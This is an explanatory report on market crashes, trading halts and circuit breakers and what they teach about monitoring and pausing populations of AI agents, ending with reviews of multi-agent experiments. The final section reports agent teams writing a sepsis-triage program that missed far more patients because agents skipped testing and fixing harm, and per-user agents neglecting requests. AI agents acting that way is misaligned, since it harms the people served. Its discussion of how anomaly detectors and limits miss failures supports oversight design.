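On 6 May, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold anything for long, bought some of the contracts and resold many of them to one another. Each resale counted as volume, so it raised the number of contracts the selling program could sell.

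A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Let O be the number of contracts that other people trade each minute for their own reasons. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands k more times before it reaches someone who wants to keep it, so that one sale adds 1 + k trades to the volume. If the program sells s contracts a minute, its sales settle where s = 0.09 × [O + (1 + k)s], or

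s = 0.09 × O / [1 − 0.09(1 + k)].

If O is 20,000, the results are:

| Extra trades per contract sold (k) | Contracts the program sells each minute |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 2,000 |
| 3 | about 2,800 |
| 6 | about 4,900 |
| 9 | 18,000 |
| 11 or more | more every minute until the order is complete |

Nothing in the table depends on how many people want to keep the contracts. That number could be falling while the program speeds up.

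The real program sold about 35,000 contracts in its first 13 minutes, an average of 2,700 a minute, without the runaway selling in the last row. But by the end of the fall, trading volume far exceeded demand. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the staff's figures for what they called "hot potato" trading. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the total, but added only about 200 to their holdings.

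Total volume in those roughly 15 seconds was therefore about 55,000 contracts, which allowed the program to sell nearly 5,000 more, or 9 per cent of that volume. At 2:45:28, the buy orders waiting in the market totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day.

The same fund company had made a sale of this size within the previous year. It traded manually and used several programs that considered price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, or at most 250 a minute on average. The staff found that the sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes. A fixed cap of 250 contracts a minute would not have risen as other traders passed the contracts around, and a minimum price would have stopped the sale during the crash. Sellers don't always want these limits because either one would have left the fund company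 exposed to a falling market for longer.

### The five-second pause

The E-mini stopped falling when its exchange, CME, paused trading for five seconds. CME's circuit breaker, Stop Logic, guards against cascades of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price drops to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next order.

Stop Logic pauses trading if carrying out stop orders would move the price outside a set range. For the E-mini, the range was 6 index points in either direction, or about half a per cent. How far the orders would move the price depends on how many other orders are waiting to absorb them. A batch of stop orders that would have caused no trouble in the morning could therefore trigger a pause in the afternoon, when few buyers were left. The program's 9 per cent limit did not depend on the number of buyers.

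During a pause, traders can place, change and cancel orders, but no trades take place. The market then reopens as it does every morning, with an auction that sets one price for the waiting orders. This stops sellers from driving the price down by using up the last few buy orders one at a time, and it gives buyers a chance to respond to the low price. The staff found that selling pressure eased and interest in buying grew during those five seconds. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied and soon began to rise.

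The fund company's program had sold 35,000 contracts before the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 afterward as the market recovered. The pause did little to tighten the program's limit, because five seconds without trading removes only about a twelfth of a minute's volume. This suggests that the market recovered because buyers returned, not because the program slowed its selling. A single case can't prove that the pause brought them back, since such low prices might have attracted buyers anyway, but the timing makes it likely that the pause helped.

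### Pauses that nobody coordinated

US shares trade on many exchanges and private venues, and in 2010 they had no common pause of this kind. The New York Stock Exchange had price levels called liquidity replenishment points. When a share's price reached one, the exchange switched from automatic trading to a slower, manual auction for between a fraction of a second and a minute or two. Other exchanges kept trading the share and could ignore New York's price during that time, so sell orders that would have waited for buyers in New York could go to venues that had almost none.

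Many trading firms' programs also stopped when prices moved too sharply, so that people could check whether the data were wrong or the firm was taking too much risk. Some firms then went back to trading by hand. The staff found that these firms had to concentrate on only some of their usual shares because they could not keep up with a nearly tenfold increase in volume.

Stopping trading to check is prudent for one firm, but the same fall in prices made many firms stop at once and withdraw their buy orders. Amazon's health checks had a similar effect in 2025, when they removed working servers that the system needed.

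With so few real buyers left, some sell orders reached stub quotes. These are placeholder prices, such as an offer to buy at one cent, that dealers post because they are required to quote a price, and at which they never expect to trade. Many of the sell orders came from the public, including stop orders triggered by the fall in prices. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at least 60 per cent above or below their 2:40 prices. Some shares sold for a cent or less and others for as much as $100,000.

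The exchanges agreed that evening to cancel these trades. This undid some of the worst damage, but someone who had sold shares at half their earlier price got nothing back. People who bought during the crash also couldn't be sure which of their purchases would stand. The staff thought such uncertainty could make traders less willing to buy in a crisis.

The market-wide halt was not triggered, because it required the Dow to fall by 10 per cent and the index fell by about 9. After 2:30 p.m., even a 10 per cent fall would not have triggered it. Regulators had introduced the halt after the crash of 1987, which unfolded over a whole day, and it was poorly suited to a crash that took minutes. After the faster crash, they soon added halts for individual shares, which later caused other problems.

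### What caused the crash?

The staff did not name the seller, but press reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas fund company. The company said it had been one of many firms trading the E-mini and had not meant to disrupt the market. CME also defended the order, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were only about 1.3 per cent of the day's volume and that the program sold more than half of them while prices were rising.

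The program's small share of volume is a weak defence, because so much of that volume came from traders passing contracts among themselves. Kirilenko and colleagues could make a better comparison because they had data on every E-mini trade and the accounts behind it. They separated traders who ended the day with a large net purchase or sale from those who mostly traded in and out. While prices were falling, the large net sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than the large net buyers bought. The program sold about 35,000 in the same period, about as many as the entire gap.

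Other people would have traded differently without the program, so this does not prove that it caused the crash. Still, the order probably mattered. The traders who normally bridge gaps between buyers and sellers never held more than about 6,000 contracts together, less than a tenth of the order. The earlier sale also suggests that the speed mattered more than the size.

Critics have disputed other parts of the official account. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the program never placed orders priced to execute immediately, which would mean it waited for buyers instead of chasing the price down. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a later study by Menkveld and Yueshen, who found that half of the program's sell orders were market orders, which execute immediately at the best available price. Menkveld and Yueshen also argue that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund that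 tracks the same index may have broken down during the crash. Traders normally keep the two prices together by buying in one market and selling in the other.

In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, with manipulating the E-mini market on 6 May 2010 and other days by placing large sell orders and cancelling them before they could execute. He pleaded guilty in 2016. How much these orders contributed to the crash is still disputed.

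Kyle (2014), in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, argues that high-frequency traders' holdings were too small for them to have caused or prevented the crash, although their trading with one another sped up the fund company's sale. Kirilenko and colleagues classified 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. These accounts made about 34 per cent of trades by volume over the three days before 6 May and 29 per cent on the day itself. They did not detectably change how they traded as prices fell, whereas slower market makers did.

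High-frequency traders may still have done harm. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices dropped further. That amount would have been less than 2 per cent of the buy orders waiting in the market at the start of the day, but nearly twice the number left by 2:45:28. The same behaviour can be harmless in one market and damaging in another, so an anomaly detector that compared each of these accounts with its own past would probably have found nothing wrong.

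### Knight Capital's missing total

The failure two years later involved a single company, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading. On 1 August 2012, Knight made more than 4 million unintended trades in about 45 minutes and eventually lost over $460 million on them. Knight settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings of *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

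Knight's router, a program that sent orders to the exchanges, split each customer's order into smaller ones. It was supposed to stop sending these once they had bought or sold the number of shares the customer wanted. In late July, Knight installed new software on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still had code Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that counted completed shares to another part of the program without testing whether the old code still worked.

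The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old code. When 212 customer orders with this setting reached the eighth server, it kept sending small orders for each one without counting how many had gone through. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router.

Checks on single orders were of little use here because the 212 customer orders were genuine, and the problem was how many times the router repeated them. Knight limited how far an order's price could be from the market price, but the limit did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these had. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. Such a comparison would have exposed the problem almost immediately.

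Knight also had no effective limit on its total position. Unmatched trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop trading. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and having sold about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell, which together came to more than 3,000 times the limit. The position grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over the 45 minutes. At that rate, an automatic stop at $2 million would have taken effect in less than a second.

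Knight relied instead on people watching a monitoring program. The program raised no alarms and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, and its figures were inaccurate on the morning of the failure. Senior staff noticed a large position growing, but the account combined trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the trades came from.

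An earlier warning came from an internal system, which sent 97 automatic emails between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30. The emails mentioned the router and an error in the old code. Knight had not designed them as alarms, staff generally did not review them, and nobody had the job of reading them and deciding what to do. About one email a minute is not overwhelming, so this was a different problem from the alarm overload described earlier.

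Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They tried removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. This left the old code on all eight servers, and those seven began making the same mistake as the eighth. Copying a change to every server is efficient, but it can also spread a fault to all of them.

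Knight had missed these problems because its reviews mostly checked that existing controls worked as intended and did not cover what would happen if the router itself failed. Knight paid $12 million in the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule. The rule had applied since 2011, the year before Knight's failure, and required brokers to have controls that prevent orders from exceeding a preset total.

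### Nasdaq's overloaded price feed

There was no common pause in share trading during the flash crash, but on 22 August 2013 the Nasdaq exchange had to halt trading in all Nasdaq-listed shares for about three hours because the Securities Information Processor had stopped working. Everyone depended on this system, which collects price quotes for those shares from all the exchanges and sends them out as one feed.

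WatersTechnology's *Nasdaq Apologizes for Trading Disruption, Cites NYSE as Catalyst* quotes Nasdaq's account of the disruption. Each port, or connection point, had been tested at 10,000 messages a second. That seemed ample, because NYSE Arca, a rival exchange, normally peaked at fewer than 1,000 a second per port. On the day of the disruption, Arca connected and disconnected more than 20 times. As it tried to reconnect, it sent bursts of more than 26,000 messages a second per port.

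By then the system could not handle even the 10,000. Each connection used up resources, and Arca also sent quotes with wrong share symbols, which the system had to reject. Rejecting bad data is a safeguard, but here it reduced the capacity left for good data. A test with a steady stream of valid messages would not have revealed this problem. Retry storms overload services used by AI agents in a similar way.

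According to Compliance Week, the whole system could handle about 500,000 messages a second across 50 ports. A burst of 26,000 at one port would be only about 5 per cent of that, so an alarm on the total might not have gone off. Per-agent rate limits have the opposite weakness, since each agent can look normal while the total is too high, so an operator of a large system needs to monitor both the total and the individual parts.

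The overload then exposed a hidden software flaw. IR Magazine's *nasdaq trading outage caused unprecedented events* reports that software flaws also prevented a switch to the backup system. Nasdaq blamed the flood of messages for starting the failure, but admitted that several of the problems were within its own control. ThinkAdvisor's *nasdaq on tech glitches some exchanges fault some not* (2013) reports that Nasdaq also said high-frequency trading had played no role. Nasdaq was defending its reputation, but the admission about its own software makes its account more credible.

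NASDAQ spent most of the halt arranging an orderly restart with other exchanges, regulators and traders. Its parent company, NASDAQ OMX (2013), said in a statement that day that it had solved the technical problems within 30 minutes. CME's pause had lasted five seconds because the reopening auction was automatic and already in daily use.

### Using these lessons for AI agents

The fund company's mistake would be easy to repeat with AI agents. An operator might let a group of agents start new tasks in proportion to the number of messages they exchanged in the previous minute, assuming that a busy group is getting a lot done. If the agents get stuck and send the same problem back and forth, the limit loosens when it should tighten. A fixed cap avoids this, as does a limit based on something the agents can't inflate by talking to one another, such as a database's spare capacity.

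Knight's experience applies even more directly to a company whose agents make payments. The company can keep a running total of all their payments, check it immediately before each one goes out, and stop payments automatically when the total reaches the limit. The check has to keep up at the busiest times, or the total will be wrong, as Knight's was. Someone also has to be responsible for handling warnings and have the authority to disconnect the agents before anyone knows the cause of a problem.

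Markets have several advantages that most populations of agents lack, including a common price. When the E-mini fell, anyone watching could tell within seconds that something was wrong, even without knowing why. Ten thousand agents that write software, answer customers and book travel have no comparable number. An operator can track error rates or spending, but a serious failure may not affect either.

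Ownership is also clearer in markets. Every E-mini trade has an account on each side, so Kirilenko and colleagues could reconstruct the crash, and US law makes brokers responsible for controlling the orders they send to exchanges. Because the exchanges knew who had traded what, they could cancel thousands of trades afterwards. On Moltbook, it was often unclear how many agents one person controlled. Many agent actions, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person, also can't be undone.

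CME could pause everyone because all E-mini trading happens on its system. A company can do the same with its own agents, and a model's provider can stop serving every copy. But if agents from many companies work across the internet, a pause by one service may send them to another, as it did with share orders in 2010. A five-second pause does a trader little harm, but pausing an agent halfway through moving a database may leave the database unusable.

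The right length for a pause will also be different for AI agents. Five seconds was a long time for trading programs, but a language model may need longer than that for a single step, and a person may need several minutes to understand what a group of agents is doing. More importantly, the pause in the E-mini gave time for buyers to come in who had different interests and information from the sellers. Copies of one model may not differ in this way. If a shared flaw leads them all to make the same mistake, they will probably keep making it after the pause unless the operator uses the time to change their instructions, give them new information or bring in someone else to decide.

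## Why did single-stock trading halts fire together in 2015?

After the flash crash, US regulators and exchanges gave each share its own version of the pause that had helped steady the E-mini. From June 2010, trading in a large company's shares stopped everywhere if the price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, and the exchanges later extended this rule to smaller companies. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, point out that a trade at an extreme price had to happen before the pause could begin, so one mistaken trade could halt trading in a share.

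In 2013 and 2014, the exchanges replaced it with a rule called limit up-limit down, which is meant to prevent such trades. It covers thousands of securities (shares, funds and similar investments), but it pauses each one based on that security alone.

### How limit up-limit down works

Every security has a reference price, normally the average price of its trades over the last five minutes, and can trade only within a band around that price. The band is 5 per cent on either side for the largest companies and heavily traded funds, and 10 per cent for most other securities.

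The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the example of a share with a reference price of $25.00 and a 5 per cent band, from $23.75 to $26.25. If heavy selling pushes the lowest asking price down to $23.75, a 15-second wait begins, during which the share can trade only at that price. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $23.75, or the sellers cancel their orders, normal trading resumes. Otherwise trading in the share stops on every exchange for at least five minutes, and its main exchange then restarts trading with an auction.

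The wait prevents many unnecessary pauses. In 2025, securities entered it 97,195 times, but only 10,763 pauses followed, about one for every nine waits.

The reference price changes only when the five-minute average has moved by at least 1 per cent, but the band still follows a gradual fall. If a share loses 1 per cent a minute and its trades are spread evenly over time, its price is about 2.5 per cent below the five-minute average and never more than about 3.5 per cent below the reference price. The share could lose half its value in 70 minutes without triggering a pause. The band follows slow changes by design, because prices are supposed to move when news arrives, although the same behaviour is a weakness in an anomaly detector.

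### The morning of 24 August 2015

Share prices around the world were already falling when US markets opened on Monday, 24 August 2015. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces a summary of the SEC staff's study of that day. SPY, the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened at 9:30 a.m. 5.2 per cent below Friday's close. By 9:35 it was down 7.8 per cent, and by 9:40 it had risen above its opening price.

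The rule halted trading 1,278 times that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, and the other 220 were in ordinary shares and other securities. Most exchange-traded products are funds that hold shares or bonds and whose own shares trade on an exchange. About 80 per cent of all exchange-traded products had no halts.

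An average day in the summer of 2014 had about 29 pauses, according to the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Long-Lasting Straddle States* (2017). If securities paused independently, the daily number would rarely exceed 45. Pauses cluster somewhat even in calmer times. In 2025 there were 43 a day on average, and if they had been independent, one day in ten would have had more than about 52. The busiest tenth of days actually had 76 or more, although part of this spread comes from securities that paused several times.

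### Funds that nobody could price

Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. To do this they need to know what those shares are worth, but on 24 August many of them had not started trading on their main exchange.

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opens shares partly by hand on volatile days. It had opened only 38 per cent of the S&P 500 companies listed there by 9:35, and 86 per cent by 9:45. Suppose 60 of a fund's 100 equal holdings have not opened, and a trading firm expects them to open between 2 and 12 per cent lower. Even if the firm knows the exact value of the other 40, its estimate of the fund's value covers a range of 6 percentage points. The firm can protect itself by offering to buy only at the bottom of that range, or by not offering at all. In the opening minutes, exchange-traded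 products had over 90 per cent fewer shares on offer or sought near the current price than usual.

A pause can also make other securities harder to trade. A firm that buys one fund often sells a similar one to limit its risk, and it can't do this while the similar fund is paused. Moise and Flaherty cite a 2009 study by Jiang and colleagues that found that a pause in one security was followed by heavier trading and wider gaps between buying and selling prices in related ones. Similarly, if several AI agents need the output of an agent that a monitor has paused, they may miss deadlines or repeat requests, and their own monitors may then pause them too.

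Late openings were only part of the explanation. A large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index also had extreme price swings, although all Nasdaq-listed shares opened on time. Of three big funds that hold the same S&P 500 companies, trading paused in only one.

The late openings also affected the market-wide halt. Since 2013, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 has been enough to stop all US share trading for 15 minutes. But the official index used Friday's closing price for any NYSE share that the exchange had not yet opened, so it showed a fall of only 5.2 per cent. Based on the latest trades on all exchanges, SPY's holdings were down 8 per cent. The threshold might have been suitable if the index had used current prices.

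### Why some funds paused again and again

A public comment letter to the SEC, *The ETF Stress Test of August 24, 2015*, reports that trading in one fund, which held shares chosen for their usually stable prices, paused at 9:30:35, 9:36:15 and 9:42:15. Each pause lasted at least five minutes, so the fund traded for at most 100 seconds between the first pause and the third. By the letter's count, which differs slightly from the SEC's, 216 of the 317 products that paused did so more than once.

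Many of these pauses slowed the recovery. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*, reports that 60 per cent of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows. Most exchange-traded funds were listed on NYSE Arca, an exchange that limited how far reopening auction prices could be from earlier prices. SEC staff concluded that these narrow limits had slowed the funds' rebound and might have caused more halts, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*.

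Suppose a fund with holdings worth $40 a share has dropped to $30 and trading has paused. The auction can raise the price by at most 5 per cent, so the fund reopens at $31.50. With a 5 per cent band around that price, buyers can push it up only to about $33.08 before trading pauses again. It reopens at $34.73, pauses at $36.47 and reopens at $38.29, where $40 is finally within the band. The recovery takes three pauses, or at least 15 minutes. If the auction could have set any price, one pause might have been enough.

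Each limit is reasonable alone, since the auction limit protects investors from a badly wrong opening price and the band protects them from a sudden jump. Together, they kept the fund's price away from its real value and triggered another halt when the price moved back.

### Which funds paused?

Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, looked for properties that distinguished the funds that paused. Of the 1,569 exchange-traded funds they counted, 302 (19 per cent) paused. Gerig and Murphy, who worked at the SEC, excluded funds with unusual bands or incomplete data. This left 926 funds, 231 of which had paused. For each property, they compared the quarter of funds with the highest values with the quarter with the lowest:

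| Property of the fund | Chance of a pause, highest quarter compared with lowest |
|---|---|
| Correlation with the S&P 500 over the previous 40 trading days | 21 times |
| Jump in trading volume that morning | 7 times |
| Drop in waiting orders at the opening | 5 times |
| Volatility over the previous 40 trading days | no clear difference |
| Usual share of the fund that changes hands each day | one third |

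Correlation with the index was by far the best predictor of which funds paused. Among the more heavily traded funds, 51 per cent of those that held US shares paused, compared with 7 per cent of international funds and 4 per cent of bond and commodity funds. Investors who want to get out of the US market quickly are likely to sell funds that follow it closely, and those funds had larger jumps in volume and drops in waiting orders. But correlation still predicted pauses after Gerig and Murphy controlled for both, so something else was probably involved.

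This study covers one morning and can't show that correlation caused the pauses. But a fund's own past volatility did little to predict whether it would pause, and limits set from each AI agent's own history have the same weakness.

Wider bands did not prevent the problem either. In 2015, the rule doubled the bands for the first 15 minutes of trading, when prices normally move more. Yet 180 of the 231 funds (78 per cent) first paused then.

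### Recalibrating the rule

The exchanges first changed the opening reference price for securities with no opening trade. The rule had used the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices, which could be far from any realistic price. From July 2016, it used the previous day's closing price instead.

The SEC's Cornerstone analysis found that securities with no opening trade then paused less often. But they more often spent five minutes or longer in a "straddle state", in which the best buying or selling price is outside the band and nobody can trade at it, but no pause begins. Some of the drop in pauses therefore came from securities that still could not trade normally, so counting pauses alone would have overstated the improvement. The analysis also left 24 August out of most of its calculations as an outlier. That makes sense for describing ordinary days, but the results provide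 little evidence about the kind of day the rule exists for.

Before the next change, other exchanges could resume trading after ten minutes even if a security's main exchange had not reopened it. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017), they must wait for the main exchange unless it has a technical problem, and nobody may trade without a price band. NYSE Arca also let the price limits in its auctions widen, which the SEC expected to allow reopening prices further from earlier trades. For the $40 fund in the example, this could prevent the second and third pauses.

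The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) made the rule permanent and ended the doubling of bands in the first 15 minutes of trading. This narrowed the bands at the time of day when most of the funds had paused, but it also removed the sudden narrowing at 9:45, which had caused trouble too. Moise and Flaherty simulated a share with a reference price of about $106. Just before 9:45 it could trade between about $95.40 and $116.60. At 9:45 the range shrank to between $100.70 and $111.30, so a previously acceptable price of $100 was now outside the band. In real data from 2014, an unusually large share of waits and pauses came in the five minutes after the bands narrowed.

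The evidence is mixed on whether the rule works better than the one it replaced. Moise and Flaherty found fewer pauses among large companies and heavily traded funds, but more among other securities. They found no overall drop in cancelled trades, their rough measure of trades at clearly mistaken prices. Their data end in August 2014, before the later changes. The committee of exchanges that runs the rule reviewed 2025 and saw no need to recalibrate the bands, although pauses had risen by 22 per cent in a year.

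A proposal that the SEC rejected shows how hard it is to choose one percentage band for thousands of securities. The exchanges wanted to narrow the band from 10 to 5 per cent for about 2,000 less heavily traded funds, arguing that these were less volatile than the large companies that already had the 5 per cent band. The SEC's main objection, in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Disapproving the Twenty-Third Amendment* (2024), was that the exchanges had pooled all the funds' trades in their analysis. Twenty funds accounted for 80 per cent of the shares traded, so the results hardly reflected the rest.

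The exchanges had also measured volatility from second to second. The typical fund in the group had about 2,900 price updates in a trading day of 23,400 seconds. Its price therefore appeared not to move for at least 20,500 seconds, which made the fund look less volatile than it was. An operator who sets a threshold using the pooled actions of thousands of AI agents could make both mistakes, because a few very busy agents may supply most of the data and idle ones will look safe.

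The exchanges now propose to extend price bands to overnight trading, which they expected to begin on 6 December 2026, according to the SEC. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) describes their proposal for temporary overnight bands of 20 per cent, the figure that private overnight trading systems already use. The exchanges plan to collect data under these bands and then propose better ones.

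None of these changes makes a halt depend on how many other securities are pausing at the same time. After 24 August, NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* listed a circuit breaker based on the number of halted securities as a possible remedy. Such a rule could easily be set to trigger at 1,278 halts but not at the usual few dozen. But it would also stop trading in the 80 per cent of exchange-traded products that had no trouble, and traders may need those prices to value the rest.

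### Halting a whole market: China and the United States

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 per cent. The breaker was triggered on its first day, 4 January, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. The index reached the 7 per cent threshold about six minutes after trading resumed from the first halt. On 7 January, this took about two minutes, and trading ended for the day within half an hour of the opening. The regulator suspended the breaker from the following day.

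US markets halt all trading when the S&P 500 falls by 7, 13 or 20 per cent in a day, and only the 20 per cent halt closes the market for the rest of the day. Before 2020, they had used a halt of this type just once, in October 1997. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the index fell by 7 per cent and set off a 15-minute halt on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. Prices often kept falling afterwards, and on 16 March the index closed down 12 per cent. The fall did not reach 13 per cent on any of the four days, and the US kept its thresholds.

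The spacing of the thresholds probably explains much of the difference. After the first halt in China, a further fall of 2 percentage points closed the market until the next day. In the US, it would have taken another 13 points. Chinese investors also could not sell shares on the day they bought them, so anyone who bought during a fall had to hold them overnight. The two markets have different investors, who were reacting to different news, so this is far from a controlled comparison.

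### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

Traders who expect a halt may sell early, while they still can, and their selling can trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. Similarly, if AI agents know that a shared limit is about to stop them all, each could have an incentive to finish its own work first.

China's regulator said that some investors had sold early as the index approached the thresholds. Moise and Flaherty also review a study by Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004), which found that traders became more active as the US trading halt of October 1997 grew more likely. In a laboratory study they also review, Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (2001) found that a circuit breaker made people trade sooner but did not affect how well prices reflected information.

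The magnet effect is hard to isolate because a price falling fast towards a threshold will often reach it anyway, and heavy trading is normal in a sharp fall. Researchers need to know what would have happened in the same fall without a threshold. The laboratory study can provide this comparison, but its participants did not face the losses of a real crash.

Other evidence suggests that the effect is weak for short pauses in single securities. About eight out of nine 15-second waits at the edge of the band end without a pause, whereas most would end in one if traders always rushed to sell there. Brogaard and Roshak (2016), also cited by Moise and Flaherty, found that the single-stock pauses introduced in 2010 reduced extreme price moves, although prices became slower to reflect information. A rush to sell also can't explain the 60 per cent of halts on 24 August that came while prices were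 rising.

The magnet effect is therefore most plausible when the halt is long and the threshold is close, as in China. A five-minute halt gives most investors little reason to rush to sell, but being unable to sell until the next day can be very costly in a crash.

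## What has been measured as AI agents multiply?

Unlike markets, where trading programs follow fixed instructions, experiments with language models can show what happens when agents divide up work, talk to one another or leave a problem for someone else. Most of these experiments involve no more than a few dozen agents, and several only compare a single agent with a team of one fixed size.

### From one agent to a team of nine

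In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming jobs to one agent and to a team of nine, with eight coders and a project manager that divided the work. They ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, a program that met the safety goal would treat at least 27 people and cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between the safety goal and the cost limit.

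The teams' programs caught fewer cases than single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, or 16 to 17 more missed patients out of 28. It was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

The other job involved a program that recommends news articles, where the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this job, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. An operator therefore can't use a model's result on one task to predict how a team will do on another.

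The records of the sepsis runs suggest why teams did worse. With Mythos Preview, agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, so they noticed harmful results less often. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix the problem. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Across all five models, single agents' programs caught 24 points more cases than teams' programs. That gap shrinks to 4 points after accounting for whether any agent tested the program, noticed harm and attempted a fix. On the news task, the same behaviours explain only 16 per cent of the gap, and even that could be chance.

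Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap. Reviews of each coder's work did not reliably help, whether the reviewers were other coders, separate agents or the manager, and even when they had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The table shows how other arrangements compared with the plain team, averaged over the models:

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Recommendations free of misinformation (percentage points) |
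|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with a written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both lead and specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program, with authority to change any file. Adding this role was enough for the team to match a single agent on the sepsis task, but it had almost no effect on the news task without the specification. An independent ethics lead also helped teams of 11 and 12 agents that wrote consulting proposals, at least with Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap on that task.

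All five models come from one company. Every programming team had one manager and eight coders, not counting any separate reviewers, so the experiment can't show whether a team of 90 would be worse.

### One agent for each user

A team that shares a goal can appoint a leader. This is harder when each agent works for a different person. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared one agent that served every user with a team in which each user had their own agent and the agents could message one another. They used up to five models and 77 scenarios in four settings, all with too little of something to satisfy everyone. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of them:

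| Setting | Agents in the team | Measure | One agent for all | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 4 to 16 | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing a queue before a software release | 4 | Value of merged changes, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Patients booking at a full clinic | 17 to 52 | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

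In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip. The single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

The computing budget provides the best evidence on group size. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent with GPT-5.6-sol. For Sonnet, that is about 2.6 active agents in a team of four but only 1.6 in a team of sixteen. Such a team would not trigger an alarm for excessive activity. However, the larger teams worked on different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole decline.

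Adding a lead agent told to rank everyone's jobs by value helped at every team size. With the lead, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent, but teams of sixteen did not.

Having a lead agent made little difference to the personal assistants, because their problem was unread messages. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the user's request, but it had the request in view only 47 to 67 per cent of the time when it ordered. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases, 46 per cent succeeded without any change and 47 per cent succeeded when only a lead could check out. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73 per cent.

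Even agents with the same correct information can get in one another's way. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, had 16 agents choose between a server that could process six jobs a round and one that could process two. In one test, agents running on a small GPT-6 model could see how many requests each server had received. All 16 chose the larger server, the ten it rejected all moved to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting all moved back. The group needed four rounds to finish work that the servers could have done in two.

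In a later test, giving each agent a different number spread the requests better with two models, even though the agents had no instructions for using the number. The random delays suggested earlier for retries work in a similar way. Ezaki and colleagues did not vary the group size, so their result shows how closely copies can act together but not how the problem grows with more agents.

### Conventions and tipping points

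An anomaly detector's baseline records a population's habits, but agents can form new habits among themselves. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied this with a naming game. In each game, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list, gaining 100 points if the names matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five games and didn't know that it belonged to a group. Groups of 24 still settled on one name with all four models tested. Groups of up to 200 also did, after a similar number of games per agent.

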